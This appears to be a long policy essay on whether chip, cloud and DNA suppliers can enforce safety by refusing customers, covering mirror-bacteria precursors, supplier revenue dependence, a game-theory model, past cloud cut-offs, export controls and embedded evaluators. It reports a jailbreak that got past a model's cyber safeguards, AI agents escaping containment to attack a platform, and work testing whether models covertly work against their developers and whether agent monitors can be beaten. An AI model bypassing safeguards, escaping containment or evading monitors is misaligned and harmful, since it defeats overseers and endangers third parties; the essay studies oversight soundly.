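Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making one, because the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it. They thought making one would take at least another decade. They called for an end to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, asked funders not to support it, and recommended considering controls on some of the technologies that would make it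 possible. Restrictions on mirror-image precursors would be one such control.

Some of the precursors are better chokepoints than others. Some mirror-image amino acids are ingredients of ordinary medicines, and chemical companies make them in bulk, so one company's refusal to sell them would achieve little. The building blocks of mirror-image DNA have a much smaller market, mostly among researchers. Refusing to sell those could cause significant delay, at least until a determined group learned to make them itself.

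Chemists who work with mirror-image molecules object that these have valuable uses. The body's enzymes break them down slowly, which makes them attractive as drugs, and the molecules cannot reproduce. Other sceptics doubt that a mirror bacterium would find enough to eat, although the scientists behind the warning point out that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no mirror-image form. Because the danger is distant, controls would disrupt few businesses now, but they would burden present research to prevent something that may prove impossible.

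A supplier could restrict mirror-image DNA with less disruption to drug research by judging orders by length rather than quantity. A drug developer might need many grams of DNA building blocks to make a strand a few dozen bases long, whereas a single copy of a bacterial genome weighs almost nothing. But even the smallest genome that scientists have used to run a free-living cell has about 531,000 base pairs. A seller of precursors cannot tell how long the customer's DNA will be, but a company that makes mirror-image DNA to order can. It could supply short strands for drug research and refuse long ones, or sets of pieces that would join into a genome. Ordinary screening software could help, because scientists write mirror-image DNA with the same four letters.

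## Whether a supplier would turn away a paying customer

A DNA provider that declines one order often loses only a few hundred dollars. Microsoft would lose far more by cutting off OpenAI, from which it received $10 billion from July to September 2026. Premise 3, that the supplier would give up the sale, is therefore most doubtful when the customer is one of the largest AI developers, whose mistakes could also do the most harm.

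### What the largest developers are worth

The $10 billion Microsoft received from OpenAI in one quarter was almost 11% of Microsoft's revenue for that quarter, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relays TechCrunch. The total includes payments for cloud services and payments under an agreement to share OpenAI's revenue, and Microsoft does not say how much came from each. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) notes that Microsoft made less from either Xbox or search and advertising.

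As of January 2026, commercial customers had contracted to pay Microsoft $625 billion in future. OpenAI accounted for 45% of this, or about $280 billion, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*. Most of OpenAI's share presumably comes from its October 2025 promise to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

Nvidia also depends on a few buyers. Three direct customers provided 36% of its revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia*. But a direct customer may be a server maker that sells to many others, so the figure does not measure how much Nvidia depends on any one developer.

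These sums overstate what a refusal would cost while chips are scarce, because the supplier could rent the same chips to somebody else. Microsoft has been so short of chips that it already makes paying customers wait, serving its own products first, its researchers second and Azure customers last. Still, it would struggle to find new customers for $280 billion of services, and the shortage may end before the contracts do.

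Some contracts forbid the supplier to cut off the customer. Google and Amazon signed such a contract, Project Nimbus, with Israel in 2021. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quoting *The Guardian*, reports that the companies cannot suspend Israel's access even if it violates their terms of service. Israeli officials wanted this protection partly because they feared that employees or shareholders would press the companies to withdraw. A developer that spends as much as OpenAI could presumably bargain for similar protection, although Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX let SpaceX cancel.

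### Suppliers that own part of their customers

Microsoft owned 24% of OpenAI in September 2026. Amazon had invested up to $8 billion in Anthropic by April 2025, according to The Decoder's *AWS reportedly faces customer frustration over Anthropic usage limits*. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and xAI. The OECD lists growing cross-shareholdings among the common features of AI computing markets.

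When a chip or cloud supplier invests in an AI developer, much of the money comes back as payment for the supplier's chips or cloud services. If the supplier refused to serve that developer, it would lose the sale and reduce the value of its shares in the developer.

A supplier that has invested in a developer may know more about it than an ordinary supplier would. Jing, a lawyer who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into these partnerships, argues that a compute provider necessarily learns about a customer's training schedules, model design choices and research priorities. This is probably an overstatement for ordinary cloud contracts, under which the provider normally cannot see the customer's code and data. But a partner that adapts its chips to the developer's models, or receives reports as a shareholder, could well learn these things. The suppliers most likely to notice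 recklessness may therefore be the ones that would lose the most by acting on it.

A supplier that sells its own AI models has the opposite temptation, to hinder customers that compete with it. Jing worries that SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude, could raise Anthropic's prices or degrade its service at a critical moment. But she also considers that SpaceX might compete less hard because it earns so much from Anthropic. She worries too that Nvidia could favour the developers it has invested in when it allocates scarce chips, though she says no public evidence suggests it has.

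Nvidia has tried to influence which customers other suppliers serve. In July 2026 it began promising small cloud providers that it would rent their chips if they could not find customers. This made it easier for them to borrow, and in return Nvidia wanted a share of their revenue. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint and based on unnamed sources, Nvidia told some providers to rent only to customers it approved. Some resisted, and within two months Nvidia had paused some of the deals. Some Nvidia employees had worried about antitrust law, but the sources could not give the precise reason for the pause.

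Nvidia's aims seem to have been commercial, as it preferred to spread the capacity among several smaller AI companies. But a chip designer would need the same power to approve a cloud provider's customers if it wanted to enforce safety standards on developers that rent computing capacity. Even with $36 billion of commitments, not every provider agreed to give Nvidia that power.

### A game with two suppliers

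Suppose two cloud providers, A and B, could each serve a developer whose business is worth 10 in profit. If both offer to serve it, each gets half the business. If one refuses, the other gets all of it. Each cell of the table gives A's profit first and B's second.

| | B serves | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A serves | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
| A refuses | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Supplier A earns 5 more by serving the developer if supplier B also serves it, and 10 more if B refuses. A therefore earns more by serving whether or not B does, and the same is true of B. If A refuses on principle, the developer still gets its computing from B, and B's profit doubles.

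Now suppose that serving an irresponsible developer exposes a supplier to a possible penalty, where

expected penalty = probability of the penalty × liability.

A supplier's profit from serving is then 5 minus the expected penalty if the other also serves, and 10 minus the expected penalty if the other refuses. There are three outcomes:

- Below 5, both suppliers serve.
- Between 5 and 10, one of them drops out and the other serves alone, because the whole of the business is still worth the risk.
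- Above 10, both refuse.

The developer needs only one supplier with enough capacity, so a penalty on suppliers will stop the developer only if it outweighs the value to a supplier of all the developer's orders.

| Probability of the penalty | Liability at which one supplier drops out | Liability at which both refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 200 |
| 20% | 25 | 50 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |

Shareholdings raise these thresholds. Suppose A owns 24% of the developer, whose value would fall by 50 if both suppliers refused. Once B has refused, refusing would cost A the 10 in profit and another 12 on its shares, so A refuses only if the expected penalty for serving exceeds 22. If A instead owns no shares but sells competing models, and would gain 6 from the developer's collapse, it refuses after B does if the expected penalty exceeds 4. The supplier that is easiest to persuade may therefore be the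 one with the worst motive, which is to profit from a competitor's collapse.

Unlike a fixed penalty, damage to reputation is greater for a supplier that serves alone, because the public notices the last company still serving a notorious customer. Suppose a supplier loses 3 in goodwill by serving if both serve, but 12 if it serves alone. If B serves, A makes 2 by serving and continues. If B refuses, A would lose 2 by serving, so it refuses too. Both suppliers may therefore serve for years, and then both stop soon after one does. Campaigners could stop both by pressing only A. If they added a little more than 2 to A's losses from serving, A would refuse and B would follow.

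### What could outweigh the sale

A penalty would have to be enormous to make turning away a customer as large as OpenAI worthwhile. In late 2026, OpenAI was paying Microsoft at a rate of about $40 billion a year. If two-thirds of that was profit, roughly the gross margin on Microsoft's cloud business as a whole, Microsoft was making about $27 billion a year from OpenAI. A penalty with a 5% chance of occurring would have to exceed $500 billion to outweigh one year's profit. The penalties in California's SB 53 are tiny by comparison, and only developers pay them.

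Premise 3 is much more plausible for milder refusals, such as pausing a single workload, than for cutting off a customer. If Microsoft halted one training run for a month, and that run accounted for 5% of OpenAI's business with Microsoft, it would give up about $110 million in profit. At the same 5% probability as before, a liability of a little over $2 billion would be enough to justify the pause.

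An insurer could replace an unlikely liability with an annual premium. In the game, a supplier with a 5% annual chance of a liability of 200 should expect a premium of at least 10, which would eliminate its profit on the developer. But this deters the supplier only if the insurer charges more for supplying risky developers. If the premium is the same whomever the supplier serves, insurance weakens the deterrent, because the insurer pays for the harm.

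Fear of regulation helped create the DNA providers' first consortium, and Thermo Fisher left Xinjiang after a senator called for a crackdown. But this fear is a weaker motive for giving up a very large customer, because if one supplier did so and that persuaded legislators they didn't need a new law, every other supplier would benefit without losing a sale.

### Parler and Unit 8200

Two well-known cut-offs give some idea of what moves a cloud provider in practice. Neither customer was an AI developer.

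In January 2021 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Over several weeks AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. On January 6 a crowd of Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol. Google and Apple then removed Parler from their app stores, and a group of Amazon employees demanded that AWS drop it too. On January 9 AWS told Parler that it would suspend service at the end of the next day, because Parler could not reliably find and remove violent posts. Parler sued on January 11, claiming that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice and that AWS was favouring Twitter, another customer. A federal judge declined to order AWS to restore the service.

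Microsoft's case developed more slowly. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, reportedly began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure in 2022. In May 2025, current and former employees protesting Microsoft's work for the Israeli military interrupted most of the main speeches on one morning of its developer conference, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. That month the company said that, as far as it knew, it had kept its human rights commitments. On August 6, *The Guardian* published an investigation of the phone-call archive. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) opened a formal review under the law firm Covington & Burling and noted that its standard terms prohibit such use.

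On September 25 Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Investigators relied on Microsoft's own business records, including records of how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands, and did not open the customer's files. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that Microsoft had told Israeli officials late in the previous week.

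| | AWS and Parler | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|
| Event that prompted action | Attack on the Capitol, January 6, 2021 | *Guardian* investigation, August 6, 2025 |
| Time from that event to the cut-off | 4 days | About 7 weeks |
| Stated reason | Parler could not control violent posts | Terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians |
| Evidence | Posts on the network | Microsoft's business records |
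| Notice | About a day | About a week before the announcement |
| What the supplier withdrew | All hosting | Some storage and AI services |
| Customer's response | Lawsuit | Officials played down the effect |

AWS could act within days because anyone could read the posts. Microsoft took longer and found less because it had promised its customers not to look at their files. Smith acknowledged that *The Guardian*'s sources had information that Microsoft could not get itself. A cloud provider investigating a developer's safety tests would probably also need information from a leak or a journalist.

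Unit 8200 seems to have used the delay to back up its data. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli news reports in which military officials said that the unit had expected the decision and made backups. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that the unit planned to move the data to AWS, according to CBS News. Amazon did not reply to the newspaper's questions.

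Microsoft also lost business it had not refused. *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Israeli military's computing units had moved large parts of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and the defence ministry wanted a smaller contract with Microsoft. This resembles the game when one supplier refuses, except that Microsoft lost more than the disputed sale. Parler's case looks more like the version with reputational losses, since three large companies dropped it within three days. The cases may differ partly because Amazon and Google had agreed under Project Nimbus not to suspend Israel's service.

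### Whether pressure or evidence moved them

Outside pressure could explain both cut-offs. AWS had known about Parler's violent posts for weeks but kept hosting it until the attack on the Capitol made the site notorious. Microsoft had hosted Unit 8200's archive for about three years and opened its formal review only after a newspaper described what was in it. Globes reports that Microsoft was also thought to fear legal and regulatory trouble in Europe, where it stored some of the data.

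But pressure does not explain Microsoft's timing very well. Employees had disrupted its conference in May without getting the contracts cancelled, and the company acted in September only after it had evidence that a specific unit had broken one of its terms. It also did much less than its critics wanted. The Israeli military kept its Windows and Office licences, and Human Rights Watch (2025), which called the decision "an important first step", asked for a comprehensive review of Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli authorities. Microsoft seems to have investigated because of pressure, but to have decided what to withdraw based on the evidence. In Parler's case, AWS had evidence before pressure made the matter urgent, so the cynical explanation fits AWS better.

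Neither refusal cost the supplier much. Parler was a tiny part of AWS's business, and Microsoft disabled only some services for one unit of a ministry. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how a cloud provider would treat a developer that brings in a tenth of its revenue.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a more relevant comparison. The attack caused a scandal and probably breached some supplier's terms, but Microsoft evidently kept OpenAI as a customer. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI that quarter, well above the average of about $6 billion a quarter over the previous fiscal year. Microsoft may have imposed conditions privately, or it may have hosted none of the tests, since OpenAI also has a cloud contract with Amazon. It could also reasonably have thought that an accident OpenAI admitted did not justify cutting the company off. But a supplier that wanted to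 excuse its most valuable customer could have made the same arguments.

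## Who decides that a developer is cut off

Premise 4 is that the decision to cut off a developer is made by someone entitled to make it. A contract that lets the supplier refuse service isn't enough to satisfy this premise, because the supplier often has a financial stake in the decision. The decision-maker needs authority that the developer accepted in advance or that a law confers, and someone else must be able to correct the decision-maker's mistakes.

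### Four ways to decide

| Arrangement | Who finds the facts | Who chooses the sanction | Speed | Appeal | Likeliest abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier decides alone | The supplier | The supplier | Hours to weeks | To the supplier, then to a court over the contract | Hurting a competitor or excusing a partner |
| An industry body sets the rule | Usually each supplier | Each supplier, under the rule | Months or years to agree the rule, days to apply it | Only if the members create one | Rules that suit the largest members |
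| An independent body makes the finding | The independent body | Each supplier separately | Weeks or months | To the body about facts, to the supplier about the sanction | Findings that suit whoever pays the body |
| A public authority orders the refusal | The authority | The authority | Hours for an emergency order, years for a lawsuit | To a court, if the law allows it | Political favour or revenge |

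A supplier that decides alone can act quickly, and it already has the customer's billing and traffic records. But the customer may not get an impartial hearing until after the cut-off. Parler could sue AWS over the notice it was owed, but its site was already offline by then.

An industry body can write its rule before any particular customer is in trouble, which makes favouritism harder. The gene synthesis consortium writes its rule in advance and leaves each member to decide which orders to fill. Beal and Alexanian defend industry drafting partly because governments have not done the work. A US advisory board asked for clearer rules on controlled sequences in 2006, and no government has since built the capacity to maintain the necessary database. Beal and Alexanian would add government penalties only after most of the industry has adopted a standard, for companies that still ignore it.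 A similar body for AI would struggle to be neutral, because its likely members, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, own shares in developers or compete with them.

If an independent body makes the finding, a supplier can no longer invent the facts, but it might still ignore them when billions of dollars are at stake. If every supplier instead automatically refuses to supply a developer after an adverse finding, the body in effect imposes the sanction, although nobody gave it that power or asked it to weigh the consequences.

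Of the four, only a public authority can claim to act for the public, and it can bind every supplier in its territory. It can act slowly, as when California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, or very quickly, as the US government did in June 2026.

### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work.

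Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's investor and cloud provider, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, citing one unnamed source, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns about the models with senior officials that week. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Jassy spoke to the Treasury Secretary.

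At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it would comply, but it disputed how serious the flaw was. Officials had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also do. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent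 process set out in statute.

The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. It stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic's promises seem to have mattered too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had pledged to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

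The settlement does not show who was right about the danger. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. If so, the order protected nobody from that technique. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, and the government has not published a technical case that outsiders could compare with its results.

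### What the order lacked

A public authority issued this order after a supplier informed it. The order applied directly to the developer, and there is no mention in these accounts of Amazon withholding any service. DNA providers do something similar when they report a suspicious customer to the FBI. A supplier gives up much less by reporting a customer than by refusing service, and here reporting was also more effective. If Amazon had only stopped offering Fable 5 through its own cloud, customers could still have got the model from Anthropic, Google or Microsoft.

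The government had published no criteria from which Anthropic could tell what kind of jailbreak justified a recall. The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export, and outsiders could read it only after Bloomberg published it on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that officials cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreign nationals from all countries. The essay also questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user never receives the model's code or its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Because the order's legal basis is so uncertain, it is doubtful that the government was "someone entitled to make the decision".

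Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. That may be true even if Amazon's report prompted the evaluation.

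No independent party reviewed the order while it was in force, either. Anthropic recovered its models by negotiating with the department that had restricted them, and the government researchers who tested its new safeguards worked for the same department. An outside company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls.

The secrecy also led to speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out, since the Department of War had already designated the company a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), which reports this speculation, argues that the Commerce Department could end it by publicly explaining what the threat was, how to remove it, and how likely other companies' models were to have the same weakness. Any company could have used that information to avoid a similar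 order.

The president's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary procedure under which companies could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the procedure. Ghaffary and Eastland report that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight may not feel free to decline such a request.

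The episode produced a draft of the missing criteria, a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that Anthropic began developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily other people could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, since the prompt was apparently simple. The companies would need to say how much each score counts before anyone could use the scale to decide when to cut off a developer. They also sell the models it would be used to judge.

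### Evaluators inside the companies

Supplier enforcement through an independent body needs someone who can see a developer's safety work, which a cloud provider normally cannot. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a role in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that work on their risks could keep up. His first step was for each leading company to admit a permanent team of outside evaluators with access like an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.

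Such a team could have supplied much of what was missing in earlier cases. If it had been inside OpenAI that summer, it might have learned of the agents' message board in May. In the dispute over Fable 5, it could have run Amazon's technique on other models and told both sides within days whether Anthropic's comparison was accurate.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow. His objection applies less to evaluators who can publish unwelcome findings than to companies that decide for themselves how fast to develop AI. It still applies to the evaluators' terms of access, because the developer writes them.

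The White House accord of September 29 gave outside evaluation official support. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the single page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe four layers of oversight:

1. Technical controls monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems where they should not be.
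2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, so each company can choose whichever suits it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but her question is fair. Google and Nvidia are also suppliers, but none of the four layers concerns whom they supply.

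### What existed by December

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

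Anthropic's later arrangement with METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, gives the evaluator considerably more independence. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. Anthropic is also recruiting evaluators for the lower tiers, and those on the lowest need its permission to publish.

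OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo's team of six will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

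Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

METR, an outside group, has already published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on October 20 and November 5. On October 22, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

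None of the terms these companies have announced requires an evaluator to inform a developer's suppliers, and none of the suppliers in these accounts has promised to act on a finding. Suppliers can read the published reports. But if developers lost computing power because of adverse reports, they would have a strong reason to admit fewer evaluators and show them less. A supplier could counter this by making evaluator access a condition of its contract, so that a developer would gain nothing by shutting evaluators out.

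According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei has since set out principles for a law, which he regards as a minimum, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, had 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report may not appear until February 2027.

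### A minimum procedure

Suppliers could write a fair procedure into their contracts without waiting for a law. It would need at least six parts:

1. **Published trigger.** The contract states what conduct can lead to a refusal and what evidence the supplier needs. The supplier publishes the same terms for every large AI customer.
2. **Notice.** The supplier tells the developer in writing which trigger it has met, shows it the evidence, and says what would put the matter right.
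3. **Time to cure.** The developer has a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, to fix the problem or reply. It can comply under protest and still ask for a review.
4. **Graduated steps.** The supplier starts with a warning, then caps the developer's compute, and cuts it off only if the cap fails.
5. **Protection of third parties.** Businesses and people who use the developer's existing models keep their service during the dispute, and get several months to move if the supplier eventually ends it.
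6. **Independent review.** Somebody who works for neither side, and who did not make the original finding, decides by a fixed date whether the developer met the trigger and whether the sanction was proportionate.

A cap suits AI better than a sudden cut-off. Under a cap, the developer can keep serving its customers by reducing research and training, and the supplier doesn't need to inspect any of the work. The contract should require the developer to prioritize serving customers over research and training, since some customers may be hospitals or banks.

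The reviewer would also need power to award compensation. Otherwise, a supplier could seriously damage a competitor by cutting it off and lose nothing when the reviewer ruled against it. But very large awards would deter suppliers from acting, so a refund of fees and a credit for lost computing may be a reasonable limit.

### A developer that disputes the finding

Suppose a developer rents 1,000 megawatts of computing from one supplier and uses 300 for customers and 700 for research and training. If an AI agent escapes containment, the contract requires the developer to stop similar tests and not resume them until an outside evaluator has approved the fix. The evaluator reports that an agent reached the internet and that the developer resumed testing two days later without approval. The developer admits both facts but argues that the agent never escaped containment, because it used an approved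 route for downloading software.

| Day | What happens | Computing for customers (MW) | Computing for research and training (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier gives notice, with the evaluator's evidence | 300 | 700 |
| 14 | The time to cure ends and the supplier imposes a cap | 300 | 350 |
| 35 | The reviewer rules for the developer | 300 | 700 |
| 35 | Or the reviewer rules against it | 300 | 0 |
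| 125 | The supplier ends all service if the developer still has not complied | 0 | 0 |

If the developer is right, it loses 350 megawatts for 21 days, equivalent to about a week of all its computing. An immediate cut-off lasting until the same ruling would have stopped all its computing for five weeks and taken its customers offline. The developer could avoid even the smaller loss by pausing the disputed tests under protest until the ruling.

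If the developer is wrong and refuses to back down, the procedure lets it do the equivalent of 24.5 days of full-scale research and training before the ruling. An immediate cut-off would prevent this work, some of which may be dangerous. A supplier could shorten the periods, but the reviewer needs enough time to understand a technical dispute.

The example also shows why the wording of the trigger matters. The parties agree about what happened, so better monitoring would not settle the case. If the contract had said "reaches the internet without specific permission" instead of "escapes containment", the developer would have had little to dispute. The procedure is weaker against a developer with several suppliers, because the developer could make up for one supplier's cap by renting more from the others.

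### When there is no time

An emergency may leave no time for any of this. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the case for the government's action in June. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access at once and argue about the technical merits later. The attack on Hugging Face is a stronger reason to act at once. OpenAI's agents broke in within days of getting back onto the internet, so such an attack could be over before a 14-day time to cure had ended. Amodei expects the danger to grow, and warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents could cause economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

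The procedure therefore needs an emergency step. The supplier could suspend a specific workload immediately if it had written evidence of serious harm under way or likely within days. The suspension would end after 72 hours unless the independent reviewer extended it, and the supplier could not impose another on the same evidence. By comparison, the order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. In the example above, the developer would lose about two days' worth of its total computing if all research and training were suspended by mistake for 72 hours.

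A supplier might still declare too many emergencies, particularly if the developer is a competitor. The reviewer's power to award compensation would discourage this, as would requiring the supplier to publish its reasons once it is safe to do so.

Urgency can excuse issuing the June order without a hearing, if officials sincerely believed the danger was immediate, but not the lack of criteria, which they could have published before Anthropic released the models. It also doesn't explain why nobody outside the Commerce Department reviewed the order in the 18 days that followed, when the models were already offline.

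## When governments order suppliers to refuse

In June 2026 the US government used export law to take one developer's models offline for 18 days. It has used the same law since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies. Export controls are the strongest form of supplier enforcement, because a public authority makes the decision and suppliers face penalties if they make the sales anyway. But the restrictions are based on the customer's nationality and ownership, regardless of how safely it develops AI.

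### The rule of November 2026

For several years Chinese companies could rent the chips that US law kept them from buying. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, a much larger Chinese company, signed a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 more through a Japanese provider.

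BIS acted against this practice with an interim final rule, which can take effect before public comment. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

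TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, with more credit for operations on longer numbers:

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × length of the numbers in bits.

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). A data centre therefore passes the 12,000,000 threshold when it rents the listed companies 758 H100s (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026) or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

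That is very little by the standards of advanced AI. At 34% of that peak speed, 758 H100s would need about six years to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The licensing rule therefore covers a great deal of harmless work. If a Chinese drug company wanted to rent 800 H100s to design medicines, the data centre would need a licence, which BIS might grant after a case-by-case review. The rule exempts only "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or content for shoppers and social media users.

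Nationality is at least a practical trigger for refusal, because a supplier can look up where a company is headquartered but not whether it tested its models properly. Even so, Tan warns that renters can hide behind shell companies or spread a training run over several data centres.

### What a seller has to find out

US export law treats a seller as having "knowledge" of a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of that use. The new rule makes it much harder for a seller to claim ignorance. The seller must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to answer or can't, BIS presumes the seller knows of a forbidden use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping anything.

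The seller must also look beyond the data centre's direct customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that access counts towards the threshold if a customer from an unlisted country is training models for a Chinese company. Access at other sites that share computing work with the data centre also counts.

These duties continue after delivery, when Nvidia no longer controls the chips. If a data centre later rents more than the threshold to listed companies, its operator needs a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. The seller must warn the recipient about this, according to National Law Review (2026).

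Data centres that were already serving listed companies on a significant scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "significant" here or specify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

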